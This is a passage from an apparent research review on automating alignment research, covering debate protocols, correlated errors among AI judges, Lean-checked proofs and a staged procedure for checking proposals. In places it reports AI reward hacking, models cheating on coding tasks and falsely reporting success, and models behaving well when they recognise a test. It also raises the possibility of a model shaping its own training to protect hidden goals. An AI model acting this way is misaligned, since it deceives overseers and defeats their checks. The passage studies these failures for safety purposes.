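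Later researchers have had to make the comparison testable. Stańczak and colleagues, who include Hadfield, wrote that its implications for language models "remain underexplored", but chose not to prescribe technical details either. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as mostly conceptual and offers an optimisation problem that developers can implement. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's result to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract gives an AI agent an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can change in response to it, so researchers should measure whether it does.

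Economics has been less useful for predicting how dangerous AI will be. The economist Robin Hanson argued that the burden of proof falls on people who think AI will differ radically from the agents in the large principal-agent literature. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, examined that literature and consulted economists. They concluded that it covers different situations, rarely with agents smarter than their principals, and that small changes in its models' assumptions alter the results. Hanson replied that critics could say the same of any theory. His reply is a fair defence of building new models, but it doesn't show that the existing ones apply to AI.

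Carlier and Davidson also overstated a result, which is easy to do when reporting on another field. They first wrote that the literature confirms that agents will earn "rents", meaning gains that the principal can't prevent because it can't monitor the agents perfectly. After a reader pointed to a standard model in which the agent earns none, they changed "will" to "could". Another reader noted that they hadn't described how they searched the literature, which makes it hard to judge their claim that relevant models don't exist.

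### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) borrowed from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. It proposed that two AI systems argue over a question while a person judges which is right. It showed that a judge who can only do quick calculations could, in theory, settle far harder questions this way than by checking an answer alone.

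For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge doesn't have time to test every number. Bob thinks the total is wrong, so Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. After 20 such steps, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

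The theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and face a judge who follows the rules without error. Irving and colleagues called the complexity arguments "analogies only" and said that the method depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their one experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the agents could not show false pixels, so this was easier than an argument in words.

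When people tried debating in words, the assumption of unlimited computing power did not hold. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, described dishonest debaters who could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In the primes example, Bob would know that Alice's total was wrong but not which half contained the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the rules. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice then has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins, so a confusing argument gains Alice nothing. However, true arguments also lose if their conclusions depend delicately on many uncertain steps.

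An earlier version of this paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition. Three of the current coauthors, from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed it. They could do this because the theorem's assumptions were stated precisely. An equally definite error would be much harder to find in a loose comparison between rewards and contracts.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if a circuit of a given size can compute the answer to a question, a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate about it. For a circuit with a million gates, 23 bits are enough. They also showed that proving certain lower bounds on the number of bits the judge must inspect would solve open problems about circuits, so the work is useful to complexity theorists too.

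Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a useful gain but still not far above chance. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

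Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges on a panel were all alike, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with a wrong answer corrected theirs. This is worrying for a method that relies on the truth being easier to defend, though the pattern reversed in more varied panels.

Complexity theory also suggests that more rounds make debate more powerful, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic problems. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and it helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Harder problems might need more rounds. There is also early evidence that debate is useful in training. *Debate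 Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares it with ordinary training on grades from an AI judge.

Debate resembles what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge, because complexity theorists had studied similar contests since 1981 using different terms. But noticing the connection was a small part of the work, and researchers then spent eight years finding out which assumptions failed and changing the method.

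### Papers written from other papers

David Demitri Africa lists five properties that determine how quickly AI will automate a research task: how easily people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many domains the task combines. Drawing analogies between disciplines rates poorly on most of these.

A blogger called dhealy tried to automate these attempts anyway. *Automated alignment research abductively*, a LessWrong post, describes a system named Liz Lemma that reads one or more papers and writes new ones in response. In the first example, dhealy gave it Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper and one about auctioning sponsored questions in chatbots, and mentioned an interest in principal-agent problems. Liz Lemma wrote four papers in about half an hour.

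One of these, "Query Steering", considers a chatbot that can run either of two searches. One would be more informative for the user and the other would earn more money. The chatbot chooses the lucrative search when

ΔV ≤ *w*ΔB

where ΔV is the value the user loses, ΔB is the extra revenue and *w* is how much the system cares about revenue. If *w* is 0.5 and the lucrative search earns 10 units more, the chatbot will choose it as long as the user loses no more than 5.

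This follows almost immediately from the assumptions. A system that maximises the user's value plus *w* times revenue will accept any loss to the user that is smaller than the weighted revenue. The formula doesn't seem to depend on the theory of incomplete contracts, since it would apply to any adviser who earns a commission.

It is still unclear whether real chatbots behave this way. To find out, researchers would have to measure the user's loss and the company's revenue on a common scale, then vary the revenue at random while keeping the loss the same. If the formula is right, the chatbot should start steering users once revenue passes the threshold, and the value of *w* estimated from some searches should predict its choices on others. A chatbot instructed to promote a sponsor might instead do so however much the user lost. Researchers have already run experiments in which chatbots promoted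 randomly chosen products, so a test like this is feasible.

The post accepts that the generated papers are flawed, with assumptions that fail and "ideas that don't quite translate". It suggests that voters, annotators and a committee could pick out the good ones, and that people probably still need to be involved.

Of the 22 generated papers the post lists, 18 respond only to papers on alignment and machine learning, yet economic concepts such as public goods, externalities and shadow prices keep appearing in their titles. Six of the 22 titles mention audits. Titles are only rough evidence, but the system seems to apply the same few economic ideas to whatever papers it is given, much as Chen and colleagues' AARs converged on a few published methods.

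The system wrote about 200 papers in a few days across economics, computer science and mathematics. In *The Abductive Frontier*, dhealy assumes that each is worth 20% of a human paper and puts the total at about 20 human papers, although 20% of 200 would be 40, and either figure is a guess. The system also reviewed its own papers, and all scored below 70. Mathematics papers scored lowest, which dhealy takes as a sign that the reviews work, because language models were worse at mathematics. But errors in a proof may be easier to spot than errors in an economic model.

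### Safety findings in ordinary machine learning papers

A less ambitious idea is to search machine learning research for results that matter to safety but were not presented as safety research. For example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko helped him win a war game's national championship in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting loopholes in the rules. Lenat was studying how programs discover useful rules of thumb, but safety researchers now treat this as an early example of specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally without achieving their purpose.

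The two literatures study similar systems, so this kind of search doesn't rely on a distant analogy. Researchers can also often rerun an experiment to see whether the result still holds. When people in AI safety suggested this kind of search a few years ago, they doubted that language models could understand the papers well enough, but that is much less of an obstacle now.

The search still needs a way to recognise safety findings described in other terms, since a paper might report the same behaviour as a bug, a shortcut or a clever solution. Training the system on researchers' feedback could make it miss more of these findings, because it would learn to return the kinds of result those researchers already consider important. Researchers could measure what it misses by withholding some known examples, such as Eurisko, and counting how many it finds.

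### Whether unusual combinations pay off

Studies of scientific publishing give some idea of how often unusual combinations succeed. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee et al., 2013) analysed 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in each paper's reference list, it calculated whether other papers cited that pair together more or less often than chance would predict. It defined a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table shows the share of hits among papers from the 1990s.

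| Typical pair of journals in the paper | Few or no unusual pairs | At least a tenth of pairs unusual |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | 5.82% | 9.11% |
| Less conventional than in most papers | 2.05% | 5.33% |

The most successful papers added some unusual references to a very conventional base, which only about 7% of all papers did. Papers that were unconventional throughout succeeded barely more often than average. For alignment, this favours building on established work and importing one outside result over trying to merge two fields.

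Unusual combinations do better on other measures. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) found that highly atypical papers were the most likely to disrupt existing research instead of consolidating it. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) cites evidence that novel papers are more likely to reach the top 1% by citations, but can take longer to be recognized and tend to appear in less prominent journals. Early citations would therefore be a poor way to judge an automated system's most unusual ideas.

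Unusual combinations also seem to fail more often. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) describes a study in which patents that combined technologies in new ways had both more failures and more successes. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) likewise describes novel research as having more potential for breakthroughs and a higher risk of failure.

As with LBD hypotheses, many failures are never published, so these studies probably understate the risk. They also mostly measure success by citations, and a paper can be cited often because its mistakes are interesting. Researchers chose the combinations in these papers deliberately, so there is no reason to expect that 9% of the unusual combinations produced by pairing journals at random would be hits.

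## Why errors get past reviewers and how to check the outputs

A system that recombines existing literature is useful even if most of its ideas are bad, as long as researchers can pick out the good ones. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that alignment researchers often can't, and may not notice when they have chosen badly.

### How a wrong safety assessment could look right

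Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. Before deploying a new model, people and agents combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is too low, the developers may confidently deploy a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

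Researchers can only measure proxies for alignment, such as scores on honesty tests, so someone has to judge how well a proxy predicts behaviour elsewhere. Developers who want a more capable model have less of this problem, since a coding benchmark measures something close to what they want. Proxies can also fail in ways a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name and behave well. People rarely make the mistake of revealing a test this way, so a reviewer might not check for it.

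Human approval is also a poor guide to correctness. Developers train agents partly on people's ratings, so agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones catch half of the total. If training eliminates every error they caught, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain, and the same reviewers would catch only 18% of those.

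Experts can also agree on something false. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and computer scientists spent decades trying to find ω. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is 9/4. A reviewer who shared that confidence might have rejected a correct result.

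Combining evidence adds another difficulty. Suppose ten experiments find no sign of scheming in a new model, and each would have had a 30% chance of missing it. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that all ten might rely on one assumption, such as that a language model behaves like a character it learned from human text. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten experiments would miss scheming if it is, the chance of missing a scheming model is about 10%. Developers could rely on a few key experiments instead, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them.

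In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, an overoptimistic safety assessment may not come to light until the model is deployed, and by then it could be too late to correct the mistake.

There is good evidence that AI models share errors, but less evidence that training leaves behind the errors people can't see. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These results show that models can produce misleading work, but not that it gets past reviewers, since the developers caught it.

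### What a benchmark can settle

Chen and colleagues reply to this argument directly. They write on their project's blog that in their experiments "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Their paper is more careful and contrasts benchmarks chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement.

The careful version is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. Setting the standard before seeing any results still helps, because an agent then can't win reviewers over with a persuasive write-up. Flaws in the benchmark remain a problem, because an agent that makes hundreds of attempts may well find them.

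AI models already do well at research when a score measures success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had 20 models design and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

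Models do worse when they judge a proposal before anyone runs the experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals for which experienced researchers had a clear preference. It estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. The labels also record what researchers preferred, not how the projects turned out, so a model could disagree with them and be right.

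Someone also has to create the benchmarks. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says this is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research and groups it with conceptual work when considering what AI can automate. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants to give AI many more safety tasks with numerical scores, but accepts that people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising. One question frmsaul considers hard to score is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is Bowkis and colleagues' main worry.

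Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to measure. They suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. Researchers could test the forecaster on past models, but it might still miss a failure with no precedent.

The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Agents can already reduce failures that someone has defined and measured. Developers can't conclude from those reductions that they have measured the right failures, or that a model that does well on all the tests is safe.

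### Judging the work and judging how it was done

When people can't fully check a piece of research, they also consider where it came from. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and he calls examining the work itself output-focused evaluation. A physicist can check a string theory textbook by working through its equations, while most other people would have to ask who wrote it and how. Most assessments combine the two.

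Reviewers usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague was trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to believe this about an AI agent, which may have learned to produce work that merely looks good. Reading an agent's paper as carefully as a colleague's may therefore not be enough.

A good output can also come from a bad process. In the cardiac arrest study, omega-3 helped the rats, but the system had probably ranked fish-eye disease so highly because its software misread an abbreviation. Anyone who looked only at the experiment would trust the system's next suggestion too much.

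One way to evaluate an agent's process is to test it on tasks where people can check the answers, but an agent that is reliable on those tasks may be unreliable on others. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects that are too recent for the agent to have read about. Another option is to give non-specialists questions that only specialists can answer unaided, and see whether they reach the right conclusion with AI help. Both tests would at least give developers an error rate for the kind of judgement they need.

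Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. When they used probes instead of the models' written answers, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13% to 9%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were just as correlated as those in the written answers.

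Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because scientists have a good record of evaluating experiments. He is less confident about conceptual research, but hopes that automated experiments will improve the methods for evaluating it. Bowkis and colleagues attribute more of that record to repeated testing and less to scientists' judgement. If they are right, a good record in physics or biology is weak evidence about decisions that developers have to get right the first time.

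### What a second check adds

Suppose a system produces 10,000 proposals, of which 50, or one in 200, are good. For comparison, about one in 600 of the candidates on Preiss and Stevenson's best list later appeared in print. A check that passes 80% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones would pass 40 good proposals and about 498 bad ones, so about 7% of what passed would be good.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two checks both accept a bad proposal:

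*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of bad proposals that each check accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0, the checks are independent and only the first term remains. For two checks that each accept 5% of bad proposals, a correlation of 0.26 raises the share that passes both from 0.25% to about 1.5%. The table applies this formula to the 10,000 proposals, assuming that two different checks make independent errors on the good ones.

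| Checks | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 32 | 25 | 56% |
| Two checks with a correlation of 0.26 | 32 | 148 | 18% |
| A second check that repeats the first one's errors | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| One stricter check that passes only 1% of bad proposals | 40 | 100 | 29% |

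The 0.26 figure is the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families, using one type of probe. Within families, the correlation was 0.36. But mixing families hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. The rate was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher across families. Differences in accuracy mattered more than mixing families. Likewise, in the table, one stricter check does better than two correlated ones.

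Other studies find that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

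Adding more models to a panel therefore helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time. Many of these questions were ambiguous, though, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

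The problem also appears on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

People seem to be more independent than models. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on Kohli's measure, depending on the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

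Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The test misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since neither model contradicts itself. It caught between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the models and how Gorbett and colleagues read their answers.

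### When a computer can check every step

Checking takes much less work in mathematics. In the proof assistant Lean, people or AI systems write out a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. A recent example is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than ordinary computers need.

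Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson says he worked through the proof from start to finish, taking some standard facts on trust, and concluded "It's great!" Paata Ivanishvili then found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, and Keller and Klein retracted the paper. Aaronson had missed the error even though he helped pose the conjecture and had thought about the problem for 20 years.

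In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that its research system had found using a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system completed the proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had recently settled a special case then read the proof and wrote an exposition of it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he has not yet understood the proof but believes it is correct because Lean has checked it and other experts have understood it.

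With a checker this strict, it hardly matters how many bad proofs a system produces. If Lean wrongly accepted one invalid proof in 100,000, it would probably accept none of the 9,950 bad ones in a batch of 10,000. A proof's length also matters much less than it would to a human reviewer. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the AI-generated proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

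People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the formal version of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. It also mentions a check by Jim Halverson, who co-led the project, so his check was not an outside review.

Lean also can't stop people from drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct theorem. After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson objected that the proof rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. Similarly, Lean could check theorems about AI debate, but not whether real debaters and judges meet the theorems' assumptions.

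### A checking procedure, from cheap to expensive

Most alignment proposals need several weaker checks instead. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because each one leaves fewer proposals for the checks that take more work. One example is the proposal, borrowed from Holmström and Milgrom's work on incentives, that rewarding measurable tasks less strongly would help preserve a model's good behaviour on things nobody measures.

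Systems such as Kosmos sometimes misreport papers, so the first step is to confirm that each cited source supports the claim. A language model can do a first pass for a few cents per abstract. Even a computer-checked proof can have poor citations. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for many years, found the proof's citations "often irrelevant and confusing", according to her husband, Aaronson (2026).

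The reader should also find out whether anyone has replicated the cited results. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2015 project in which researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, and only about 36% of the replications found a statistically significant effect. Even good sources can lead to a bad inference. For example, women on hormone therapy did have lower rates of Alzheimer's disease, but the therapy was probably not the reason.

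Next, someone should search both fields for the same idea under other names. The incentive proposal might appear in machine learning papers as a way to prevent over-optimisation or forgetting. Kostoff's searches showed that several supposedly new medical links were not new, and experts in other fields miss earlier work too. In 2019, physicists studying neutrinos noticed a useful formula connecting a matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that some mathematicians already knew it.

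Language models could do much of this searching, but developers should first test how well they judge novelty. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this from the research institute Ai2. Searching can't find failed attempts that nobody published. It also matters less for alignment than for claiming a discovery, since an old idea that works is still useful.

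The proposer should then state the assumptions needed to carry the result into the new field. The incentive proposal assumes that the model already behaves well without a reward and that a strong reward for something else would damage this behaviour. Stating each assumption makes the weak one easier to find, as Ivanishvili did with the lemma in Keller and Klein's proof. It also shows which proposals share an assumption and would fail together if it were false. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some shared assumptions may go unnoticed, including that a model can't influence its own training to protect its goals. If a new model learned to do this, every safety result that relied on this assumption would become unreliable at once.

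Before anyone runs an experiment, the proposer should write down a result that would count against the idea. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on coding tasks, one with a full reward and one with half, and stop when both reach the same coding score. If the second copy is no more honest than the first, the proposal has failed. Writing this down in advance prevents abandoned ideas from being presented as findings, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did. Chen and colleagues' frozen papers offered similar protection by fixing the method and its rationale before training.

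The prediction has to be specific. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers published in 2026. The models matched researchers on broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches, so a correct prediction about a broad direction deserves little credit. Even a specific prediction can come true for the wrong reason, as probably happened with baricitinib.

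An idea that passes this test should then be tested on cases that weren't used to develop it. For the incentive proposal, somebody else could choose a different behaviour to measure, such as whether the model respects users' privacy. This step catches methods that work only on the benchmark used to develop them, which Chen and colleagues found to be common when agents had a single benchmark to improve. But a held-out test gets weaker each time researchers use it to choose between methods. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Because Chen and colleagues used held-out scores to choose which methods to audit with Petri, they treat the audit as the final test. They did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

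Replication takes more effort, because another team has to repeat the work from the written description. Si and colleagues' volunteers needed more than 100 hours for each idea. People or models with different training are the best choice, since they are less likely to repeat the original mistake. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. Using a model from another company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the model's accuracy matters more than who made it. Replication can still miss an error that everyone shares, so outside reviewers would not have helped much with ω if they had all believed it was 2.

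Finally, researchers should record every failure, including proposals that failed the first check. This takes little effort per proposal but requires discipline over thousands. Without this record, nobody can calculate a hit rate. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October results and wrote, "Surely they tried it", but he could only guess whether they had. Missing failures don't make a proof less reliable, because Lean checks each proof separately. They matter a lot when a proposal has passed a noisy test, because readers need to know whether it was the only attempt or the best of 500.

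Even a complete record needs a large sample to be informative. If researchers thoroughly test 600 randomly chosen proposals and none works, they can be 95% confident only that the hit rate is below about 0.5%. The record also won't show which good proposals the early checks rejected. In the example with 10,000 proposals, one check would reject ten good ideas along with more than 9,400 bad ones, so a random sample of 100 rejects would miss all ten about 90% of the time. Mixing in some ideas already known to work and counting how many the checks reject would take less work than testing a large sample of rejects.
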